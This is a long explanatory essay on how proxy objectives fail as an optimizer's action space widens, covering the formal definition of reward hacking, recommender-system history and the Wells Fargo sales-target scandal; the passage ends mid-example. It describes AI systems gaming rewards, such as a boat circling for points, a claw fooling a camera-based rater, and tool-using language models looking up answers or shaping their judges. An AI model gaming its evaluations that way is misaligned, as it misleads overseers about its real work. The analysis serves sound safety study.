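# How objectives drift when a narrow optimizer is given a broader action space

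## Why a measure can be safe with few actions and unsafe with more

Many automated systems work by increasing a number. A shopping site's software is designed to raise sales, a video service's to raise viewing time, and companies that train chat assistants reward answers that people rate highly. The number, called the proxy objective or proxy, stands in for a true objective that is harder to record, such as whether the shopper bought something worth having. Proxies are also common outside software. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) mentions test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. People have little choice but to use proxies because, for example, a shop can record what a customer paid but has no way to record how much the customer benefited.

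How far a system can push its proxy, and how, depends on its action space, the set of actions it can take. A system that can only sort a list of products has a small action space, which becomes much larger if the system can also send messages, set prices or fill in part of an order form. Each new action makes new policies possible, where a policy is a rule that determines which action the system takes in each situation. Companies can widen an action space without changing the number that the software maximizes, and a proxy that worked well for people when the system could do little may then work badly for them.

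Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual name for this kind of problem. It holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure, but this definition omits the conditions under which that happens. A measure can be a good target for years and fail only when the system pursuing it becomes able to take a new action.

### A shop with three offers

Take a shop whose software makes each customer one offer at the checkout, and which scores the offers by revenue. Suppose an observer could also measure the customer's benefit, where zero means the customer is as well off as with no offer.

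| Offer | Revenue (proxy) | Customer benefit (true objective) |
|---|---|---|
| B, a spare cable | 1 | 1 |
| A, a protective case | 2 | 3 |
| C, a better battery | 3 | 4 |
| D, a warranty with its box ticked in advance | 5 | −2 |
| E, a useful bundle | 4 | 5 |

At first the software can make only offers B, A and C. Ranking them by revenue gives the same order as ranking them by benefit to the customer, and the correlation between the two (a measure, from −1 to 1, of how closely two quantities rise together) is 0.98. The software picks C, which is also the best for the customer. An analyst who checked revenue against a customer survey would find nothing wrong with revenue as a measure.

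Then the shop's engineers let the software edit the order form, which makes offer D possible. Across all four offers, the correlation drops to −0.55, and the software picks D. The formula and the earnings from A, B and C are unchanged. The earlier correlation of 0.98 covered only those three offers and gave no information about a fourth.

If the engineers had added E instead, the software would have picked E, and the customer's benefit would have risen from 4 to 5. Widening an action space can help people, which is why companies do it and customers often welcome it. But if the engineers add both D and E, the software picks D again, because D brings in revenue of 5 and E only 4. The software will pick a bad action whenever that action brings in the most revenue, however many good actions are added with it.

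*Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, makes the same point under the heading "more options, more problems." Arbital is a reference site on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In a slightly simplified version of the article's formula, U is the goal the system maximizes and V is what people really value, with V set to zero if nobody runs the system. The trouble occurs when the best policy for U within a narrow set of options has V above zero, but the best policy for U within a wider set has V below zero. The shop fits this pattern, since C gives the customer 4 and D gives −2. The article's own example, which is deliberately crude, is a system whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Later, with the same goal, it could give them heroin, stretch their mouths with steel fingers or build realistic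 models of smiling faces.

### Hackable proxies

It would be useful to know in advance which proxies can go wrong like this. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective. Write P(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and T(π) for its true reward. The proxy is hackable relative to a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, with

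P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

A proxy is hackable if switching from one option in the set to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. Otherwise it is unhackable, even if some switches raise the proxy and leave the true objective unchanged.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot instead earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy still omits the kitchen but is unhackable, because no change that raises the robot's score leaves fewer rooms clean. Roughly, omissions are safe as long as the omitted things combined matter no more than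 any single thing included.

Suppose the robot can now clean the cellar too, which is worth 1 to the owner but earns no reward. Cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the kitchen and the cellar scores 0 but is worth twice as much to the owner. The proxy was safe before and is now hackable, even though its formula has not changed. The reward's omissions accumulate as the robot gains abilities whose value it leaves out.

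Enlarging a set of policies can create hackability and can never remove it. The proof takes two lines:

1. Revenue and benefit agree on every pair from {B, A, C}; add D, and they disagree on the pair C and D.
2. If Π contains a pair on which the two objectives disagree, then every set that contains Π contains that pair too.

The second line assumes that the new action does not change the value of the old policies. That assumption would fail if a shop's pre-ticked boxes made customers suspicious of every offer.

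So far the software has made one fixed offer, but many systems choose partly at random, using what theorists call stochastic policies. If these policies are allowed, even the three-offer shop has a hackable proxy. Software that offers B 45% of the time and C the other 55% earns 2.1 in revenue and gives a benefit of 2.65 on average. Offer A earns 2 and gives a benefit of 3, so switching from A to the mixture raises revenue but lowers benefit.

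Skalse and colleagues prove that this does not depend on the particular numbers. In a later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse states that, over all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true objective does, or if one of the two is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies the same value. A simplified version of the proof allows policies that toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of two other policies to follow throughout. If the proxy is unhackable and neither objective is trivial, one policy is best on both objectives and another is worst on both. A mixture of these two follows the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value on each objective rises steadily from the lowest to the highest, so any policy π ties with exactly one mixture on the true objective,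 at λ = α, and with exactly one on the proxy, at λ = β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat π on one objective and lose to it on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and the two objectives rank all policies alike. The proof for policies that react only to the present situation is longer and reaches the same conclusion.

The theorem still applies if we leave out the obviously poor policies and consider only those that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only those that are almost free of randomness. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that some interesting unhackable proxy always exists, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a technical condition that the original theorem needs. In the later summary, Skalse considers this result of little practical importance, because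 such a proxy can be the true objective with a tiny change, and a designer who could write that down would have little need for a proxy.

### Why hackable does not yet mean harmful

Taken alone, the theorem would rule out almost every proxy in use, including many that work, because its definition of hackability counts any pair of policies on which the objectives disagree, even if no system would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, if the three-offer shop gets a sixth offer with a revenue of 2.5 and a benefit of −10, the proxy becomes hackable and the correlation falls to about −0.11, but software that maximizes revenue still chooses C, so customers are unaffected. The definition also counts pairs in which the policy the proxy undervalues is very good but out of reach. Skalse and colleagues give the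 example of a dishwashing robot that earns little reward for solving climate change, which is no cause for concern because the robot couldn't solve it anyway.

Whether a proxy does harm depends on which policies the system reaches and on what people had before. Neth works through an example from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. True value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. If the proxy is happiness alone, maximizing it drives beauty to zero and brings happiness to about 4.25. The resulting total of 4.25 is a loss for a society that started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a slight gain for one that started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

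The floor under beauty saved the second society. The action space matters a good deal here because a new action can lower a floor. If the optimizer could push beauty down to −3, happiness would rise only slightly, to about 4.31, and the total would be 1.3. Both societies would then have been better off without the optimizer. Neth proposes that maximizing a proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started if something the proxy ignores is above its minimum today and every reachable state where it is at its minimum is worse than today. The result does not establish how soon the decline begins. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) includes a baseline in the definition of reward hacking. This baseline is the reference policy, the existing way of acting that supplied the data on the proxy.

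### Three ways an added action breaks a proxy

An added action may raise the measure without delivering the intended benefit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such episodes, retells the best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained a system by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), using the game's score as the reward. The score included points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the race. Dharna and colleagues doubt that it would have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon, and they conclude that nobody can judge a reward function apart from its environment. A case from the strategy game StarCraft II supports this conclusion.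 The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, a plausible stand-in for winning. One kind of enemy has shields that grow back, and the trained units let the shields recover so that they could damage them again.

Tools give language models similar shortcuts. A tool is an outside function that a model can call, such as a search engine or a code runner. Lin, who formerly led the Qwen model team, warns in the March 2026 essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that reward hacking becomes "much more dangerous" once a model has tools. A model with a search engine might look up the answers to its training problems, and a coding model might find a later, corrected version of a program in the files it can access. Lin offers these as a practitioner's warnings and doesn't report how often they happen.

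The pre-ticked warranty is worse than wasted effort because it shifts a cost onto customers, where the shop does not record it. They pay for cover they did not choose, and the shop's measure treats the added revenue as a success. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe a milder form of this with a model borrowed from economics. A system divides limited effort among many qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Effort on the covered qualities is rewarded, while effort on the rest depends entirely on how far the system has adopted its designers' aims, so it ends up too low. Holmström and Milgrom made the same point about employees in 1991.

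In Wang and Huang's model, each tool adds at least one thing to check, whether the system used it correctly, and each pair of tools that work together adds at least one more. If all pairs interact, ten tools make 10 + 45 = 55 things to check, and forty tools make 40 + 780 = 820. A team that wrote three checks per tool would cover 30 of the 55 but only 120 of the 820. The share falls because of the growth rates that the model assumes. Wang and Huang's further claim, that harm grows in step as coverage falls, is less certain, since many of the unchecked pairs may hardly matter. They report no measurements, but they propose testing one AI model with tool sets of different sizes and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

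Some actions affect the judge instead of the work. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot claw that was supposed to grasp objects while a person rated its attempts from a single camera angle. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding something, and the researchers had to add visual cues for depth. Language models can influence how they are judged through the tools they use. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a study of research assistants that search the web, points out that a model which chooses its own sources also influences the information behind its reward. The judge may also be the user. In the Arbital example, heroin changes the person whose smile is the measure, and a system that talks to people every day can change what they click on, buy or approve of by gentler means. Changing the judge is the hardest failure to detect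 from the data, because it alters the numbers that should reveal it.

These problems also need different remedies. Measuring more qualities may catch harm that has shifted to something previously unmeasured, but it does little about actions that corrupt the measurements themselves.

### What "drift" means here

The shop's software maximized revenue before the change and still does, but it behaves differently because it has more actions to choose from. Drift here means that a wider action space leads to a new choice under the same formula, although the word suggests that the goal itself moves. Customers may have the same complaint for other reasons, which call for different repairs.

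A measure can also become unsafe when the optimizer searches the same actions more thoroughly. If D had been available from the start among ten thousand offers, a slower optimizer might have missed it and a faster one found it. In the typical failure that Skalse and colleagues sketch, the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then collapses as the proxy keeps climbing. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) contains suggestive evidence from language models. On one benchmark of reward hacking with tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a sibling with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The extra training is the most likely reason for the gap, but a comparison within a single model family cannot confirm it.

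In practice, the effects of greater intelligence and more actions are hard to separate, because a more intelligent system finds new uses for old actions. Arbital's definition of options includes only the policies that a system can understand and invent, so greater intelligence adds options just as a new tool does. It helps to define the action space by what engineers have connected the system to. They can then run the old optimizer with the new actions, and the new optimizer with the old ones, to see which change causes the bad behaviour.

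The customers may also have changed. If the better battery suits camera owners, and the shop begins to attract people without cameras, C's benefit may fall from 4 to −1 while its revenue, the offers and the formula all stay the same. Or the owners may have changed the goal, for example by counting each warranty sale double. That changes the revenue column on purpose, and any fault lies in a decision that somebody could reverse. Several of these changes may well happen in the same quarter, which makes it hard to assign blame afterwards.

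Finally, a system may have learned a goal other than the one its designers trained it on. Suppose that the most expensive item always earned the most revenue during training, and the software learned to push that item. When customers later stop buying expensive things, the software keeps pushing them. From outside, this can look much like reward hacking. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a common usage that distinguishes the two. In that usage, reward hacking is unwanted behaviour that scores highly on the reward used in training, so diagnosing it requires knowing what that reward was. Pushing the warranty fits this definition because the warranty earns 5, the top score on the measure that the software was trained to raise. Pushing expensive goods that nobody buys does not fit, because they earn nothing.

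## Early recommenders that only ranked a list, 1994 to 2011

A recommender is software that picks items a particular person is likely to want from a large collection. The first ones only predicted how much someone would like an article or a film, or put a list in order, and the person then made the choice. They are the closest real counterpart to the shop that could make only three offers, and their proxies mostly served users well, though not always.

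### Ratings on Usenet

Usenet was a worldwide system of discussion boards called newsgroups. By 1994 it had more than 8,000 of them, and almost everyone complained that good articles were hard to find. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system in which readers rated each article from 1 to 5 after reading it. The system used those ratings to predict how much other readers would like the article. The method, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

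A prediction starts from the reader's own average rating and adds other people's opinions, each weighted by how closely that person's past ratings correlate with the reader's. Take Ken, whose ratings average 3. Meg's ratings have always risen and fallen with Ken's, a correlation of 1, and Meg rates a new article 2 points above her average. Lee usually disagrees with Ken, with a correlation of −0.8, and rates the article 1 point below Lee's own average. The prediction for Ken is

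3 + [1 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1)] / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 4.6.

Lee's dislike counts in the article's favour.

Resnick and colleagues told users to give each article the rating they wished the system had predicted for it. For one reader and one article, it is hard to think of a number closer to the true objective. Readers also had a reason to rate honestly, because false ratings would make the system's later predictions for them less accurate. The early evidence that the system worked was limited. Four people at the University of Minnesota tried a first version and reported that, after a slow start, the predictions matched their interests fairly well.

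### Purchases at Amazon

Amazon relied more on what people bought. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) explains that the company had over 29 million customers and several million items, too many to compare each customer with all the others while a page loaded. Instead, Amazon's software built a table ahead of time that listed, for each item, the others that the same customers tended to buy. When a customer arrived, it only had to look up the items similar to those the customer had already bought or rated.

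A common way to measure similarity is the cosine of the angle between two items' lists of buyers. If the data record only whether each customer bought each item, the formula is

similarity(A, B) = (number who bought both) / √(buyers of A × buyers of B).

Suppose a small shop has six customers:

| Customer | Tent | Stove | Lantern | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
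| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the tent's three buyers also bought the stove, and two also bought the novel. But the stove has only two buyers and the novel has five, so the tent's similarity is 2/√(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82 to the stove and 2/√(3 × 5) ≈ 0.52 to the novel. The lantern scores 1/√(3 × 3) ≈ 0.33. The formula doesn't include price or profit. Someone who has bought only a tent will see the stove first, which seems right.

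### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings of films 10% more accurately than its own software did. Contestants received about 100 million past ratings, from one to five stars, and had to predict others that Netflix kept back. The measure was the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²].

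If a program predicts 4, 3 and 2 stars for films that a customer rated 5, 3 and 4, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. Squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones that add up to the same total. Netflix's own software had an RMSE of about 0.95 stars, and the team that won the Netflix Prize in 2009 reduced it to about 0.86.

Programs in the contest had almost no way to hack the reward by changing what customers watched or thought, because the ratings they had to predict already existed. Still, lower prediction error did not always serve the customer better. Correcting the prediction for a bad film from 2.5 stars to 2 lowers the error, but the customer sees no difference, because the film would rank low either way.

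The ratings were also a biased sample, since people mostly rate films they have chosen to watch. Resnick and colleagues had noticed this problem on Usenet. If readers see only the articles one system recommends, their ratings cannot show whether they would have preferred a rival system's top articles. For their next trial, the researchers planned to have participants rate every article in a fixed set.

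### What limited the damage

Software that only orders a list can put a poor item at the top, but the user still has to pick it. It can't charge a customer who has done nothing, as a pre-ticked warranty does. One of the three news-reading programs adapted for GroupLens left articles in order of arrival and just showed the predicted scores in an extra column.

Recommenders were safer when someone had selected the catalogue they ranked. Netflix decided which films to stock, which removed many bad options before the software ranked anything. Anyone could post to most Usenet newsgroups, so only those where a moderator approved articles first had this protection. Confining a recommender to one strip of a page could also help, but by 2003 Amazon was putting recommendations on most of its pages, in marketing emails and beside the shopping cart. Linden and colleagues compared the shopping cart recommendations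 to the impulse items at a supermarket checkout. Amazon's action space was already wider than a single list, and its customers' main protection was that they still had to decide to buy.

The most important safeguard was probably that the data reflected people's experience. A GroupLens reader rated an article after reading it, so a dull article with an exciting subject line would get a low score. Resnick and colleagues expected poor articles to become rarer, because people would have less reason to post what few would read. Purchases are weaker evidence, since people usually pay before they know how good something is, but a voluntary purchase is still some evidence of what they want. If a shop instead added a warranty to every tent order by default, the cosine formula would give tents and warranties a high similarity score, and the software would recommend warranties to people looking at tents.

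### What ranking was worth to users

The best measurements come from later experiments, which used better algorithms than the early systems had. They are still useful here because the software tested, like those early systems, only decided what people saw first.

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2023), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large randomized experiment at an online retailer. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, identify the retailer as the furniture seller Wayfair. Some shoppers saw products in an order based on their own behaviour, and others saw a common list of bestsellers. Personalization led people to search and buy more. Because a manipulative ranking might have the same effect, Donnelly and colleagues used the data to model how people search. They then estimated what the retailer's ranking was optimized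 for and how it affected consumer surplus, the gap between what people would be willing to pay and what they do pay. The ranking gave some weight to the retailer's profit but still raised consumer surplus substantially. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that the gains were uneven across shoppers.

The surplus estimate depends on the model, but simpler evidence from another Wayfair experiment supports it. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) compared personalized and bestseller rankings among 9 million consumers over two years. Shoppers who saw personalized rankings were 10% less likely to return their purchases and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. People send back things they regret buying, so returns track the true objective much more closely than sales do.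 Zuber works for Wayfair, but the experiment assigned rankings at random.

Smaller interventions helped too. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) used a field experiment to estimate that a retailer's recommendations created a surplus of $56,631, or 3.8% of total sales. The retailer got two-thirds as extra revenue, and shoppers got a third by paying lower prices. *How do recommendations help consumer search products* (2023), which seems to describe the same experiment, explains that the recommender only added four products that other shoppers often viewed or bought together.

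Netflix has the most detailed figures on viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues modelled the choices of two million American members among about 7,000 titles, and checked the model against a randomized experiment that changed how often different categories appeared. They estimate that viewing would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to matrix factorization, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Matrix factorization, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, describes each viewer and each title by a short list of numbers learned from past choices. All six researchers have worked for Netflix, five as employees and one as a paid contractor.

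These are effects on engagement, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit, though they expect that members who stay subscribed are better off to some degree. Their model treats a recommendation as a simple boost to a title's appeal, which could have several causes. For example, a viewer may have learned something useful about a film, or may have watched it because it was shown to them.

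*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) examines whether users still do well when a ranking serves the company. It uses hotel searches on Expedia from 2012 and 2013, about 30% of which had shown hotels in random order. In simulations, a ranking designed for consumers was worth $12.20 more than a random order to each person who booked. A ranking designed for revenue was worth $9.30 more, about three quarters as much. The two came close because many people stop scrolling early, so a site that fills the top places with expensive, unappealing hotels loses bookings.

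Researchers disagree about how far this holds. Greminger notes that Ursu (2018) and Compiani and colleagues (2024) found larger conflicts between revenue and consumer welfare in the same data. The disagreement is over how much a good hotel gains from a higher position in the list. Greminger's model reproduces the observed fall in bookings down the list better than the kind of model the others used, which is a good reason to prefer its results. But it assumes that the site earns a fixed share of each price, and it leaves out paid placements. A site that earns more from certain hotels has a different proxy, which might no longer agree with consumer welfare.

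### When ranking alone served people badly

Popular items have an advantage in many of these methods. Cleo, in the purchase table, already has a tent and a lantern. If the shop adds up each remaining item's similarity to both, the novel scores 1.03 and the stove scores 0.82, because nobody has bought a stove and a lantern together. So Cleo sees the novel first, although a camper probably has more use for a stove. If Cleo buys the novel, it gains another buyer and a stronger link to camping gear.

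Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) review research on this bias in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*. They report that recommending what similar customers bought can concentrate sales on already popular items, while recommending items with similar content tends to spread sales out. At Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that a return to matrix factorization would make viewing much less diverse. GroupLens had a related fault. If the first few readers overrated an article, others would read it and correct the score, but if the first few disliked it, the people who would have enjoyed it might never read it. The harm in these cases is mostly that people don't find things they would have liked, which ratings and sales figures don't record.

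The order of a list can also cost people money. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 600,000 households that rented films through their televisions, randomly varying the films' prices and positions on the screen. High prices put people off less when a film appeared further to the left, where they looked first. In simulations, the most profitable arrangement left consumers with 8.44% less surplus than the arrangement that was best for them. But several commonly used recommenders were no better for consumers, so a company that ignored profit could do as much harm by ranking poorly. The effect of position on price sensitivity faded during the experiment, apparently because households learned that a prominent film was not always a good one.

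Sellers may also respond to a ranking. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) used Expedia data to estimate that personalized recommendations raise consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue if hotel prices stay fixed, but that consumer surplus falls by 5% once hotels can adjust their prices. A hotel that appears mainly to people who like it has less need to compete on price. The recommender still only ranks a list, and the loss comes from how hotels change their prices in response.

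### From ratings to clicks

A practical weakness of ratings is that many people don't bother to give them. Resnick and colleagues saw that each reader would be tempted to wait for others to read and rate first. Their four testers in Minnesota soon gave up on a busy newsgroup about films because none of them was willing to read a quarter of its daily articles. Netflix later had similar trouble getting customers to rate films, according to Stray (2021) in *Beyond Engagement*, and designers turned to things users did anyway, such as clicking on a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s, Google News was selecting stories based on each reader's click history. GroupLens had already recorded how many seconds people spent on each article, but did not use those times in its predictions.

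Clicks were plentiful and required no effort from users, but people click before they see the content. Suppose 100 people see two videos in a list. Ten click the one with a plain title, and nine of them enjoy it. Thirty click the one with a misleading title, and three of them enjoy it. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, while ranking by viewers' ratings would put it second. Stray attributes clickbait entirely to this difference between what users click on and what they value.

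YouTube acknowledged the problem in March 2012 in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, a notice to people who made videos. The company had been choosing suggestions by the number of clicks they received, which it compared to recommending a television programme because many people had flipped past it while changing channels. It admitted that thumbnails and titles did not always represent a video fairly. The notice establishes that YouTube rewarded clicks, but it leaves open how much viewers lost, because it has no figures on how often misleading ones attracted clicks.

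This happened at YouTube without the software gaining a new action, because everyone who uploads a video adds an option to the list, much as the shop's engineers did when they added the warranty. An uploader who knows that clicks decide the ranking can design the title and thumbnail to attract them. Anyone could post to Usenet too, but GroupLens readers rated posts after reading them. YouTube responded by ranking videos mainly by how long people spent watching, though it still counted clicks.

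## Sales targets for cross-selling in banks, 1998 to 2017

A purchase is evidence of what a customer wants only if the customer agreed to it. At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, branch staff could open an account in a customer's name without asking, and the bank counted it as a sale. The optimizer here was a workforce of roughly 100,000 people rather than software, and managers measured them every day against a numerical sales target.

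### Eight products per household

Cross-selling means selling another product to an existing customer, such as a credit card to someone with a savings account. Wells Fargo tracked it with the cross-sell ratio, the average number of its products per household. *The "King of Cross-Sell" and the Race to Eight* (Tanglis, 2016), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, traces the ratio through the bank's annual reports. The ratio was 3.2 in 1998, when Wells Fargo merged with Norwest, a bank that already practised cross-selling. A year later the bank announced a goal of eight, a number it later said it chose because it rhymed with "great". The ratio reached 5.95 in 2009, dipped when the bank began to include customers of the newly acquired Wachovia, and was 6.27 in mid-2016.

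The measure was sensible as long as customers made the decisions. The bank estimated that an average household had about 16 financial products, so eight would be half. A household that chose to keep its mortgage, savings and credit card at one bank presumably found that bank useful. Such a household also brought in more revenue and was less likely to leave.

Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's branches from 2002 and its whole retail division, the Community Bank, from 2007. In a 2004 email to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, she wrote that paying bankers on sales per day alone was "asking for trouble" and would produce low-value accounts that nobody put money into. The email appears in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) of the bank's independent directors, the fullest account of the case. The directors had some interest in blaming managers rather than the board, but their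 lawyers conducted 100 interviews, and outside analysts worked from the bank's own records.

Branch staff had targets for the number of products they sold per day, not for the ratio itself. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Bankers who missed the target could get a bad review or be dismissed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, alleged in its January 2020 *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* that the bank dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales between 2011 and September 2016.

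Head office set each year's goal by adding to the previous year's sales. In 2002 Tolstedt rejected one manager's plan for 4% growth and asked for 10% to 15%. Suppose a branch's customers want 1,000 new products a year, and its sales goal starts at 1,000 and rises 10% a year. After five years the goal is about 1,610, and staff must sell 610 products that customers do not want. Those unwanted sales are then included in the base for the next goal. Regional managers complained about this way of setting goals, and senior managers expected only half the regions to meet the plans.

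### What branch staff could do

According to the OCC, the bank's computer systems did not require evidence that a customer had consented to a product. Staff could therefore open accounts, order debit and credit cards, and enrol people in online banking without that consent. They could also tell customers that a product came only in a package with others, or delay opening a requested account until the next sales period, when it would count for more.

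From 2002 the bank tried to measure quality by tracking the funding rate, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. It later based bonuses partly on this rate. Under one rule, a banker received credit for a new account only if it held $100. Some staff responded by moving money from a customer's existing account into the new one, and sometimes back again, which became known as simulated funding. The funding rate had become a second target, and staff could already raise it by moving customers' money.

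Customer surveys had the same problem. The independent directors describe employees who entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not reach customers who might give a poor score. This led to at least 192 numbers being deleted at one branch. Stumpf took good survey results as a sign that the branches were well run.

Successful sales methods spread much as they would in a system trained by trial and reward. Managers promoted people who sold a lot, and those people took their techniques to new branches. Arizona rose from last to first in the sales rankings within two years. Witnesses said its leader at the time combined sound management with intense pressure, and some said that this leader or subordinates encouraged bankers to sell duplicate accounts whether or not customers needed them. Tolstedt held the region up as a model, and other regional leaders went there to learn.

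### Warnings from 2000 onwards

The bank's investigators recorded 63 cases of staff manipulating sales in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Dismissals for it rose from 21 to a projected 223. In August 2004 an investigator concluded that staff felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they fell short. The investigator recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, but the independent directors found no evidence that this advice reached the bank's top leaders.

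Allegations of sales misconduct grew from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The workforce also grew, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled. In late 2013 Stumpf learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's staff each year for sales misconduct, and he took this as a good sign about the other 99%.

Regulators also missed chances to act, according to the OCC's review of its own record, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017). In January 2010, OCC examiners raised 700 whistleblower complaints with Tolstedt, who replied that the bank's culture encouraged people to complain. The reviewers found no sign that examiners then looked for the cause. Later that year, the examiners noted that they knew of no assessment of the eight-product goal's risks. They planned to test the incentive schemes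 in 2011 and 2013 but did not. In January 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had published two articles on the misconduct, the agency told the bank that a high-level review had found nothing in the scheme that would encourage aggressive selling.

The bank's monitoring caught very little of the misconduct. The OCC alleged that about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding in 2014, and that the bank, applying its threshold, sent an average of three of them for investigation. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016, fewer than it allegedly dismissed for selling too little.

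### Harm to customers and effects on the ratio

The first large count, in a 2016 settlement, covered 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorized. The bank's consultants later raised the total to about 3.5 million accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016. Both counts are based on suspicious patterns, and nobody has established how many of the customers had agreed. The number of employees involved is also unsettled. The OCC alleged hundreds of thousands in its 2020 charges, but referred to thousands in the January 2025 decisions that closed the last of these cases.

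Most of the suspect accounts cost customers little money. Among accounts that never received a deposit, 1.7% incurred fees that the bank did not reverse. By November 2019 the bank had refunded at least $42.9 million, or about $12 for each of the 3.5 million accounts. Managers who counted only fees could therefore believe, well into 2015, that customers had suffered no harm. But the bank admitted that it had also damaged some customers' credit ratings and misused their personal information, according to the Department of Justice's February 2020 announcement, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Customers who complained sometimes compared the experience to identity theft.

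Before the $3 billion settlement, Wells Fargo had agreed to pay $185 million in penalties in 2016 and $142 million to settle a class action in 2018. The OCC (2023) announced that Tolstedt had agreed to a ban from banking and a $17 million penalty.

The suspect accounts barely affected Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio. When analysts working for the independent directors removed all the unfunded accounts, accounts with possible simulated funding and possibly unauthorized cards that the consultants had identified, the ratio fell by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo to Pay $3B to DOJ, SEC Over Fake Accounts* (2020) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission nonetheless fined the bank $500 million for misleading investors, on the grounds that "unused, unneeded or unauthorized" accounts had inflated the ratio. Both claims can be true, because the analysts did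 not remove accounts that customers had agreed to and funded but did not need.

The effect was probably also small because the bank generally closed unfunded accounts after 60 to 90 days, which soon removed them from the number of products per household, the measure investors saw. By then the banker had already received credit for the sale, so the misconduct could still help an employee a lot if they needed two more sales by the end of the day.

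### Why strong pay on one measure can be wrong

Economists had analysed this kind of scheme years before the merger. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out for employees the problem of divided effort that Wang and Huang describe in AI systems. Suppose a banker spends c hours a week on care, such as finding out what customers need, and s hours on selling. The bank can measure only the selling, and with some error. It pays a fixed wage plus a commission of α for each measured hour's worth of sales. The banker's work is worth B(c, s) to the bank, and the effort costs the banker C(c + s), which depends only on total hours. The best contract makes the combined gain as large as possible:

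B(c, s) − C(c + s) − ½rσ²α².

Here r measures the banker's dislike of uncertain pay, and σ² is the variance of the error in measured sales. The banker is willing to work up to a certain number of hours for the fixed wage alone.

By Proposition 1, if care is essential, so that B(0, s) = 0 however much the banker sells, the best commission is zero even if the banker does not mind risk. For example, let B = 10√(c × s) and C = ½(c + s − 40)². On a fixed wage, the banker is content to work 40 hours and divide them as the bank asks. An even split is worth 10√(20 × 20) = 200.

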